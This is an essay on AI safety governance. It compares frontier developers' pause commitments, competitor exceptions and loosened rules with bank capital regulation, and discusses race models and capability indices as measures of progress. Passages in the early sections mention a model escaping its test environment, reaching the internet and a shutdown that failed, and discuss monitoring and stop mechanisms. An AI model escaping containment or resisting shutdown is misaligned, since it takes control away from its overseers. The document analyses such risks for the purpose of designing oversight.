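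Since then, OpenAI has published parts of a new approach. In its September guidelines on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify them. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the November 9 launch of Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. It also reports that a stop order halts a research model's output within 35 seconds.

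These are automatic triggers for incidents, and they address the shutdown that failed in September. They don't determine when a model has become too capable for its safeguards or who should decide that a long pause can end.

### Stopping by choice

OpenAI paused twice in one summer and autumn, which shows that a leading developer can stop despite competition. But each time it acted after something had gone wrong, and it decided for itself whether to pause and for how long. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November is a partial exception because no security incident forced it, though the company still chose when to delay and for how long.

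These cases also include only the times a firm decided to stop and told the public. Outsiders don't know how often staff at any developer thought a pause was due but their leaders disagreed. When pausing is discretionary, a decision to continue may leave no record. An automatic trigger would create a record each time a measurement crossed the threshold, even if the company then overrode the trigger, making it possible to check whether overrides became more common as rivals caught up.

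It is also unclear how much public attention to the incidents contributed to the pauses. By September, OpenAI was facing pressure from politicians and the press, and its chief executive had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. A developer that crosses a threshold without an incident or press coverage will have fewer reasons to stop.

### A mixed design

A mixed design would use a rule to stop the work and judgement to decide what happens next. The version below is illustrative, and no company has adopted it in full.

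The first step is an automatic one-week pause in the relevant training run or expansion of access. It takes effect if the lower end of the developer's estimated margin falls into a stricter row of the ladder, if a model gets out of its test environment, if a required evaluation is overdue, or if a model above a certain capability is running without monitoring. The last two conditions matter because a trigger based on test results or alerts can't fire when nobody is measuring, as in the Hugging Face case.

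In the second step, a small group reviews the evidence during that week and decides which restrictions should continue. The group should include at least one person from outside the company. Like a bank supervisor, it could place the developer in a stricter row than the measurements require, but not in a more lenient one. If new tests change the estimate, the row changes too.

Whoever wants to lift a restriction must show in writing that the problem is solved. If the group can't agree or runs out of time, the restriction stays. OpenAI already applies this rule on a small scale. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

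The short first step makes false alarms tolerable. Suppose in 10 of every 100 rounds of tests, a model has reached a point where training should stop for 13 weeks. The tests catch 8 of those 10 cases but also raise false alarms in 18 of the other 90 rounds. A careful review would clear 16 of the false alarms and wrongly clear one real alarm. A review under commercial pressure would clear the same 16 false alarms and 4 of the 8 real ones.

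| Response to an alarm | Dangerous cases that go ahead | Total weeks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop for 13 weeks | 2 | 338 |
| Stop for one week, then review carefully | 3 | 134 |
| Stop for one week, then review under pressure | 6 | 98 |

The careful review avoids 204 weeks of stopped work and lets one more dangerous case through. A review that gives way to pressure avoids only another 36 weeks and lets three more through. These numbers are invented, and a developer with better tests would have less need for a review. If even one more dangerous case would be catastrophic, the developer should accept the long stops. Still, the example shows why the burden of proof matters as much as the trigger, because most of the safety in this design depends on a reviewer who can refuse.

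The design would have helped more in some of the cases above than in others. At Silicon Valley Bank, it would have forced a decision on problems that supervisors had already found. In August 2026, OpenAI's doubts about Astra would have triggered it without an incident, as long as "we cannot rule it out" counted as crossing the threshold. It would have made less difference in September, when the alert came quickly but the machinery failed. An automatic stop depends on the system that carries it out, so developers need to practise using the stop and give a named person the authority to order a shutdown.

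A numerical trigger fits Anthropic's threshold for automated research worst, because the first step has no reliable number. A date can replace the number. Every three months, for example, the company would have to state in writing whether it thinks the pace of progress has doubled, and it could not begin its largest new training run until it had submitted that statement. This would prevent the company from postponing the judgement, though it would not make the judgement more accurate.

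To resume after a pause, the developer should have to resolve the concern that caused it, not prove that the model is safe in every respect. Nobody can prove that about a frontier model, so requiring it would make every pause permanent, and the company would soon abandon the policy. After an escape, the developer should show that the fix holds against testers who try to break it. After a worrying capability result, it should show either that better tests put the model further from the threshold or that the required safeguards work. Safety research and work on the fix should continue during the pause, under whatever isolation the problem requires.

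The hardest part is finding a reviewer who can refuse a restart. American law requires two agencies to agree before a critically undercapitalised bank can stay open, and neither agency owns the bank. At an AI developer, the people who judge whether to resume usually work for the company, which loses money while it waits. An outside evaluator with a vote would help, but one that depends on the developer for access also has reasons to side with it. Until a regulator can take the evaluator's place, the developer could at least require board approval for any restart the evaluator opposes and publish the evaluator's objection after a fixed delay.

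## How exceptions and rule changes shrink a margin

A developer can follow its scaling policy exactly and still end up with a smaller safety margin. The policy may contain an exception that lowers its requirements when a competitor behaves recklessly. The developer may also rewrite the policy, or interpret a word in it more loosely so that the same promise requires less.

Anthropic adopted a weaker reading of its policy in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called ASL-3, which included security against theft of the model's weights. Some staff thought the standard required stopping even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it required less. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, describes the confusion in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) and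 calls the stricter goal unrealistic in the time the company had. On May 14, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released the model. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the main danger was that many people would get past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. This may well be right, but the company reached that conclusion just as the stricter reading would have become an obstacle to the release.

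### A simple model of the race

Competition gives developers a reason to loosen their rules even if they all fear the same disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a small mathematical model.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

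The equilibrium is the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. However, the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

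**s = μ / (e × n)**

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals mean less safety, because a team that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the benefit of cutting a corner stays the same.

If every team knows everyone's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3, for an expected value of 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth the same to it (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking it.

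The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities increases the danger because a team that learns it is weak, or that it has a close rival, has a reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

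### What the race model leaves out

The teams in this model choose once, and only the winner's AI can do harm. Real developers release one AI system after another, several systems can be dangerous at the same time, and each developer can respond to what the others do. The model also has no regulators, and no customers or employees who might reward caution.

More recent papers disagree about how much a shared danger restrains rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it doesn't restrain them at all, because a catastrophe of any size appears identically in every player's payoff and so cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying.

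*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result in a model of two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If both firms' profits grow by 20% a year when they race, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can, slowing to its pace lowers profit growth by about 10 percentage points. Both firms then do better by slowing down if racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster above roughly 10%. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, and when the risk is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

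The disagreement is over whether a firm's restraint changes what its rival does. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe if the rival slows down in response, but makes no difference if the rival will deploy anyway. This is also why Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, whereas in the one-shot race knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. A firm that can watch its rival can respond when the rival speeds up, before the rival's lead grows too large. AI developers interact repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to their situation.

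### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's exception for competitors grew over three versions of its policy. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was broader, as GovAI points out, and allowed this if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

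Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) largely made the exception unnecessary by dropping the company's commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It also separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second group on its own.

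The two columns can differ widely. For models that could help expert teams develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers won't become much more dangerous. This would probably require security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop even states from stealing a model's weights.

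Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had. According to GovAI, the company used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them, but it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' conduct matters.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
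|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
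| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, so the two promises to delay don't cover a model that is dangerous only because it helps people build weapons. The promise to delay while in the lead also lapses once competitors catch up, which is when competitive stress is greatest.

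The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noticed that the table omits the most likely case, a strong competitor with worse safeguards. The standard of proof also favours continuing over delaying. Anthropic applied its safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, but it has to delay on account of its rivals only if it has clear or strong evidence about them. It concedes that it will often lack this information. Karnofsky agrees that competitors' safeguards are very hard to observe. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and expects it to do little good or harm.

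In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. This makes clear that the appendix allows a pause but doesn't require one.

A separate check applies when Anthropic judges that the industry's systems pose a high risk and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is small. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from the board and the company's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major. Staff draft the report and the two officers give it final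 approval, so management probably has a lot of influence over that decision. Mowshowitz would require board and Trust approval for any substantial increase in capability, which would remove the need for that judgement.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower exception. If another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

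Google DeepMind's exception is looser. In 2025 the company wrote into its framework that some protections have much less value to society unless the whole field adopts them, and that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. It set no test for deciding that this condition had failed and did not promise to announce such a decision.

OpenAI's version is the best of the three for outsiders, because they would at least learn that OpenAI had used the exception. But the exception's main condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, is easy to meet once a careless rival has released a model. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally useful to a terrorist. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though withdrawing all five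 models would remove most of the risk.

A margin that depends on rivals also has no fixed minimum. Suppose developers A, B and C are 6×, 5× and 4× short of a threshold, and A and B have both promised to stay at least 10% further away than their least careful rival. C then rushes out a model that is only 2× short. A and B can now cut their margins to 2.2× without breaking their promises. If they do, the average margin falls from 5× to about 2.1×, and both can still say they are safer than C. If C later drops to 1.5×, they can lower theirs again.

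Bank capital minimums apply regardless of how much capital competitors hold. A bank with a ratio of 7% can't excuse a shortfall by showing that a competitor has 6%. An AI developer could similarly set a minimum level of protection that it keeps whatever its rivals do, and still treat comparisons with rivals as a reason to add more.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's argument for giving up its commitment has several steps, and each can fail separately. The first is that if one developer pauses, the others will continue. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and he doesn't regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer joint restraint. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the leading American companies increasingly agreed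 that a slowdown might be necessary, though none could risk slowing down alone. If that is accurate, this step is weaker than it was in February, at least for those companies.

The next step in the argument is that a company that pauses will lose its influence and its ability to do good safety research. This is plausible for a pause of years, which is what Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, but less convincing for a pause of weeks. When Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, Amodei said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, though one day's share price is weak evidence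 and they may have expected the delay to stay short.

Anthropic also has to be safer than whoever would replace it at the front. In the race model, with μ at 2, enmity at 1 and no information, removing one of five equally careful teams cuts the probability of disaster from 60% to 50%. Anthropic's withdrawal could make disaster more likely only if Anthropic is considerably more careful than the others, or if its research makes them more careful. Both may be true, but the company has an interest in believing so. In the "A Matter of Trust" part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz worries that pointing to a worse rival will become a universal excuse.

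Critics and defenders of Anthropic's reasoning also disagree about how outsiders would react to a pause. The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* objects that this reasoning ignores many effects a pause could have besides changing who leads. GovAI similarly argues that pausing would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act. Karnofsky replies that developers will spend a long time unable either to show that risks are low or to convince others that they are high. A company that paused during that time would look alarmist and might help its competitors recruit staff and raise money. He adds that a leader is in a better position to propose a draw than a company that has fallen behind.

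Anthropic's experience with biology supports the grey-zone argument. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. Even a long laboratory trial left the risk unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. But this was in February, and the public concern and calls for a slowdown that summer suggest that the political reaction to a pause can change within months.

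A company may sometimes be right to commit to a pause, even if pausing alone is usually a mistake. Karnofsky's case against committing is based partly on what he saw at Anthropic. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a very damaging pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. His testimony is valuable because it counts against his own employer.

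Bank supervisors had a similar problem with a single minimum, so they added a buffer above it with milder restrictions. Anthropic instead removed the drastic consequence and relies on public goals and the embarrassment of missing them. Karnofsky thinks these can be powerful because an achievable goal motivates staff better than an impossible one. Restrictions that tightened in steps could have reduced the pressure on the measurements while keeping some consequence for a shrinking margin.

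Critics object to the broken promise more than to the new reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was unworkable but that Anthropic should still answer for abandoning it. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, admits that staff often made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. Mowshowitz credits the company for announcing the change in advance. He also promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. People could reasonably disagree about whether a six-week pause qualifies.

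GovAI first reacted negatively to the change but became more favourable after studying it more closely. It values the new risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company, and prefers an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. It still thinks the change makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. It also suggests commitments that Anthropic could have made alone without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

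GovAI's other objection was that a company with a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. In June, Amodei called for binding rules modelled on the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. That answers part of the objection, but Anthropic's margin depends on the company's own decisions until such rules exist.

### Words that can stretch

Many companies promise so little in their policies that they don't need an exception. In the December 2025 assessment mentioned earlier, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies put numbers on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. If a company has promised only that it "may consider" a pause, it can decide not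 to pause and still comply with its policy.

The scores measure companies' written policies, so a careful company with a vague policy could do better in practice than its score suggests, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. Anyone with the measurements can see when a developer trains past a precise rule, but if the rule is vague, the margin can shrink a little with each decision and nobody can say when the company broke it.

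Anthropic's newer policy relies heavily on the phrase "strong argument". Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about which arguments are strong, and recommends that third parties decide. For now, it mostly judges its own arguments. Mowshowitz objects that a company can always convince itself if the decision matters enough.

Definitions can change too. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. That baseline was fixed, and outsiders could look it up. The current baseline is the pace of progress without much help from AI. It fits the danger better, but it depends on the company's own estimate, which could rise as progress speeds up.

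Anthropic has also made at least one definition stricter in an important respect. Version 3.0 defined its threshold for new weapons by damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but since May 2026 comparable damage has been enough. The same revision also required that the model be able to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist, so it is hard to say whether a model would now cross the threshold sooner or later than before.

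### Bank rules that became looser

Bank supervisors have recently lowered some of their requirements. In the United States, the largest change was to the leverage rule for the eight most systemically important banking groups. Previously, the parent companies had to hold capital worth 5% of their total exposures, and their main bank subsidiaries needed 6% to count as well capitalised. Regulators finalised a new rule in November 2025, and it took effect on April 1, 2026. It sets the requirement at 3% plus an amount that depends on each group's systemic importance, with a maximum of 4% for the subsidiaries.

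Regulators estimated when they proposed the change that it would reduce required capital by about $13 billion, or 1.4%, at the parent companies, and by $213 billion, or 27%, at the subsidiaries. The reduction at the parents is small because other requirements still bind them. The regulators argued that a leverage rule should be a backstop, and that this one had become so tight that it discouraged banks from holding and trading safe government bonds. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against the change, doubted that it would help the bond market much in a crisis. He expected banks to use the freed capital for shareholder payouts and more profitable business, and warned of larger losses if a subsidiary failed.

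In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for how much higher-quality capital the British banking system needs, from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. It had set the old figure in 2015. Its reasons for the change included the reduced systemic importance of some banks and better risk measurement. The benchmark guides policy but doesn't by itself change how much capital any one bank must hold.

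Britain's other change was more like a competitor clause. In January 2025 its bank regulator postponed the last part of Basel III by a year, to January 2027, to see first what the United States would do. Regulators can therefore give way to competition too, even though an individual bank can't cite a rival's capital ratio to justify lowering its own. But the delay was public, had an end date, and left the existing rules in force.

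American regulators could also estimate in dollars how much protection they were removing, and Barr could argue about the same figures. Nobody could make a comparable estimate for Anthropic's February revision, because there is no agreed unit for the safety that a pause commitment provides.

### Telling learning from erosion

A company that could never loosen its policy would be stuck with its early mistakes, and would probably write weaker rules to begin with. A useful test is whether the reason for a change would still hold if the nearest rival were two years behind. This test would allow a change based on new evidence about a threat but not one based on fear of falling behind.

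If the old rule was about to force an expensive decision, that is also a reason to demand better evidence for changing it and to ask what will replace the lost protection. The timing alone doesn't prove that the change erodes the margin, since people often discover a rule's faults only when it starts to bind.

| Change | Would the reason hold without close rivals? | Was the old rule about to bind? | What remained or replaced it |
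|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its 6× buffer, 2024 | Yes | Not clearly | A judgement that models are far enough away |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, 2025 | Yes | Yes, within days | The rest of the security standard |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026 | Only partly | Probably within two years | Public goals and reports on risk |
| US leverage rule, 2025 | Yes | Yes, which was the complaint | Risk-weighted requirements |
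| UK capital benchmark, 2025 | Yes | No, banks held more | A benchmark one point lower |
| UK delay to Basel III, 2025 | No | Yes, within a year | The existing rules |

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment reflects both learning and erosion. The company learned that the commitment distorted its risk assessments, and it would have learned this without any competitors. But it needed the argument about rivals to justify removing the commitment instead of repairing it, and it added information about the margin without making the margin larger. On balance, this looks more like erosion, even if the old commitment was unlikely to survive.

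A longer record would make the test more reliable. If a company is revising its rules only because it is learning, some revisions should be stricter and some looser. If both were equally likely, five looser revisions in a row would happen by chance one time in 32. Each company should therefore list its revisions, mark each as stricter or looser, and have an outsider check the list, because a company will tend to describe a looser rule as a clarification. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 would be a good place to start.

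A delay before looser rules take effect can also help protect a margin. American regulators published their leverage proposal in June 2025, invited comments, and put the change into effect about nine months later. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, although Karnofsky says he had pushed for version 3.0 inside the company for about a year. A developer could apply stricter rules at once but wait three months before applying looser ones, and never apply the looser ones to a model already in training. Nine months would be too long to wait to fix a faulty rule in AI, because ninefold yearly growth would use up a 5.2× margin in that time. Three months would still stop a company from loosening its rules in the week a rival launches a better model.

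## Requirements that rise during a race

Even if nobody loosens a rule, it protects less during a race, because the same margin covers fewer months once models improve faster. Some bank capital rules had a related fault, known as procyclicality. They loosened in booms and tightened in slumps without anyone rewriting them, and so amplified both. Basel III added a countercyclical buffer requirement, which authorities raise while risk is building up and release when it materialises. When its first large test came in March 2020, most countries had no buffer to release.

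### How risk models amplify a boom

Basel II let banks use risk models that rely heavily on past defaults. After several calm years, the models' estimates of risk are low, so a bank needs little capital for each loan and can lend more. When borrowers start to default, the estimates rise and the same loans require more capital, just as losses are reducing the bank's capital.

Suppose a bank must hold capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and the average risk weight on its loans rises from 50% to 80% in a slump.

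| | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Own funds | 8 | 7 |
| Average risk weight | 50% | 80% |
| Loans the bank can support | 200 | 109 |

On its own, the loss of 1 would have cut the bank's capacity to 175. The higher risk weight accounts for the rest of the fall.

Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2016), in *Pro cyclical capital regulation and lending*, measured the effect in Germany after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Banks that used their own models to set capital charges had moved only some of their loans to the new system by then, and the rest still had fixed charges. Many companies borrowed from several of these banks, so the researchers could compare both kinds of loan to the same company. Capital charges on the model-based loans rose by half a percentage point, and banks cut those loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than the others. In an earlier version of the study, Behn, Haselmann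 and Wachtel (2013) found that total borrowing by companies that relied on model-based loans fell by 5 to 10% more than that of other companies.

Risk-sensitive rules can still be worthwhile. In the model in Repullo and Suarez's *The Procyclical Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, Basel II is much more procyclical than Basel I but also makes banks safer, and society is better off with it unless bank failures do little harm. This supports keeping requirements sensitive to risk and correcting for the cycle separately.

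An AI developer that bases its safety margin on its past forecasting errors has the same problem if it made most of those forecasts during a slower period.

### From a credit gap to a buffer

The countercyclical buffer starts from one indicator, the amount of credit in the economy compared with its usual level. National authorities calculate a guide in four steps:

1. Divide all lending to households and companies by a year's GDP. Suppose the result is 150%.
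2. Estimate the long-run trend of this ratio, using only past data and a statistical filter that changes slowly. Suppose the trend is 144%.
3. Subtract the trend from the ratio. The gap is 6 percentage points.
4. Convert the gap into a buffer. The guide is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets from a gap of 10 points, with a straight line in between.

For gaps between 2 and 10 points, the formula is

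**buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8**

so a gap of 6 gives 1.25%. The buffer sits on top of the capital conservation buffer, and limits on dividends and bonuses would then begin at 8.25% instead of 7%.

The authority doesn't have to follow the guide. In a 2019 survey by the Basel Committee, around half of the jurisdictions looked at more than the credit gap and relied on expert judgement. Banks normally get up to a year's notice of an increase so they can build the capital from profits, while a cut takes effect at once.

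The maximum of 2.5% fits the historical record fairly well. The Basel Committee simulated losses using the experience of large banks between 1990 and 2019. To survive all but the worst 3% of outcomes, banks needed capital of about 4.7% of risk-weighted assets above their minimums on average, but 7.2%, or 2.5 points more, in years when credit and market volatility pointed to a higher risk of crisis. The difference is larger for protection against rarer losses. However, most of the data on extreme losses come from a single crisis.

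### Little to release in March 2020

Before the pandemic, only eight of the Committee's 27 member jurisdictions had a countercyclical buffer or had announced one. Seven of the eight released it, fully or partly, in the first quarter of 2020. The other 19 jurisdictions had no such buffer to release, though several lowered other requirements.

One reason is that the credit gap can stay low for years after a crisis, because the last boom raised the trend against which the authority measures credit. Suppose a boom raises the credit ratio from 100% to 160% and pulls the trend up to 145%. After the crash, the ratio falls to 130%, so the gap is −15 points. Even if the trend stays still, the ratio can then rise by 17 points before the guide rises above zero.

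The designers also expected authorities to release the buffer when a credit boom collapsed, but every release up to 2022 followed either the pandemic, which no credit indicator could have predicted, or a political event.

The remedy is a positive neutral rate, under which banks hold some of the buffer even when risk is normal. By 2022, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom had adopted or were adopting this approach, with rates between 1% and 2%. The Dutch and British authorities partly offset the new buffer by lowering other requirements, while the Australian and Swedish authorities did not. In October of that year, the Basel Committee (2022) supported the approach as an option for authorities.

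Canada's version is closer to what AI might need. Its Domestic Stability Buffer applies only to the six largest banks, and the supervisor raises or lowers it as its view of the risks changes. A bank that dips into the buffer doesn't automatically face limits on payouts.

### Whether releases helped

Lower requirements seem to have supported lending in 2020, but the evidence for the countercyclical buffer itself is weak. The Basel Committee compared changes in requirements with changes in lending at up to 163 banks from 2015 to mid-2021. During the pandemic, a cut of one percentage point in other common equity requirements was associated with about 3 percentage points more lending growth per half-year than the same cut in normal times. Controlling for the banks' characteristics and the economy reduced the difference to about 1.6 points, which was still marginally significant.

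For the countercyclical buffer, a similar link disappeared once the analysts controlled for bank characteristics. Few countries had used the buffer and most had set it low, so there was little to detect. Another explanation, from a study of the Canadian banking system, is that a release matters mainly to banks with little headroom, and a large effect on total lending would require much larger buffers.

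The evidence that raising the buffer restrains a boom is somewhat better, and it is more relevant to AI. Swiss authorities applied a version of the buffer to home loans, and Behncke found that banks constrained by it slowed their mortgage lending and lent less against each property.

### Why a race is the boom

A race can feel like a slump to a developer. Customers may leave, each week of delay is more expensive, and managers look for relief. Since buffers exist for periods of stress, managers may conclude that this is the time to use the safety margin.

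The required safety margin should rise when rivals speed up, even though bank supervisors release capital buffers under stress. They do so after losses have occurred, so that banks can absorb them and keep lending to people who would otherwise suffer. A race has no such losses to absorb, because capability is still accumulating, as credit does in a boom, and any disaster lies ahead. A smaller margin would mainly protect the developer's position while adding to the risk for everyone else.

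Companies find stricter requirements hardest to accept during a race. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* covers a September 2026 essay in which Jakub Pachocki argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

The comparison with a credit boom fails in two important ways. Banks are usually profitable in a boom, so they can meet a higher requirement by keeping more of their earnings. A developer can't build a safety margin out of profits, so a higher requirement directly slows development. Credit booms also end, and the bad loans eventually leave the banks' books, whereas a capability that developers have learned to produce remains when progress slows. There is therefore less reason to reduce the margin when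 the race pauses than to reduce a bank's buffer in a slump.

A simple way to make the requirement countercyclical is to define it as a number of months of progress at the current pace. The nine-month margin in the earlier sizing example would then rise from 5.2× to 11.8× if yearly growth rose from ninefold to 27-fold. The rule itself would not need to change, but someone would have to measure the pace of progress.

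### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. On a separate measure, growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024.

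Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on the index in November 2025. A year later, Epoch AI's newsletter put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. That 20-point increase is about 1.4 times the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. If index scores rise in line with the logarithm of effective compute, the nine-month margin would have had to grow from 5.2× to about 10×.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. The 2026 pace is more than two and a half times the pace before April 2024. If the baseline trend already includes one acceleration, the next one looks smaller. The same flaw kept the credit gap low. An authority should keep the same baseline for several years and publish any change to it.

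Other benchmarks can also show a different trend from the index. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up, but the fourth, based on WeirdML V2, did not. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not focused on. An authority that chose this measure would have seen no acceleration.

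### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after only the first stage of training, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in November and proposed using perplexity, an equivalent measure, as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to pass certain limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

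*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate bring as much improvement as more than five years at the old one.

This is the strongest warning from any indicator in 2026, but there are several reasons to doubt its size. The test text was a small sample from OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

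A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, around March 2026. On this account, the company was catching up, and the steep line won't last. A safety margin still has to cover the improvement, whether it comes from catching up or from a lasting acceleration. The explanation matters more for deciding how long the requirement should stay high.

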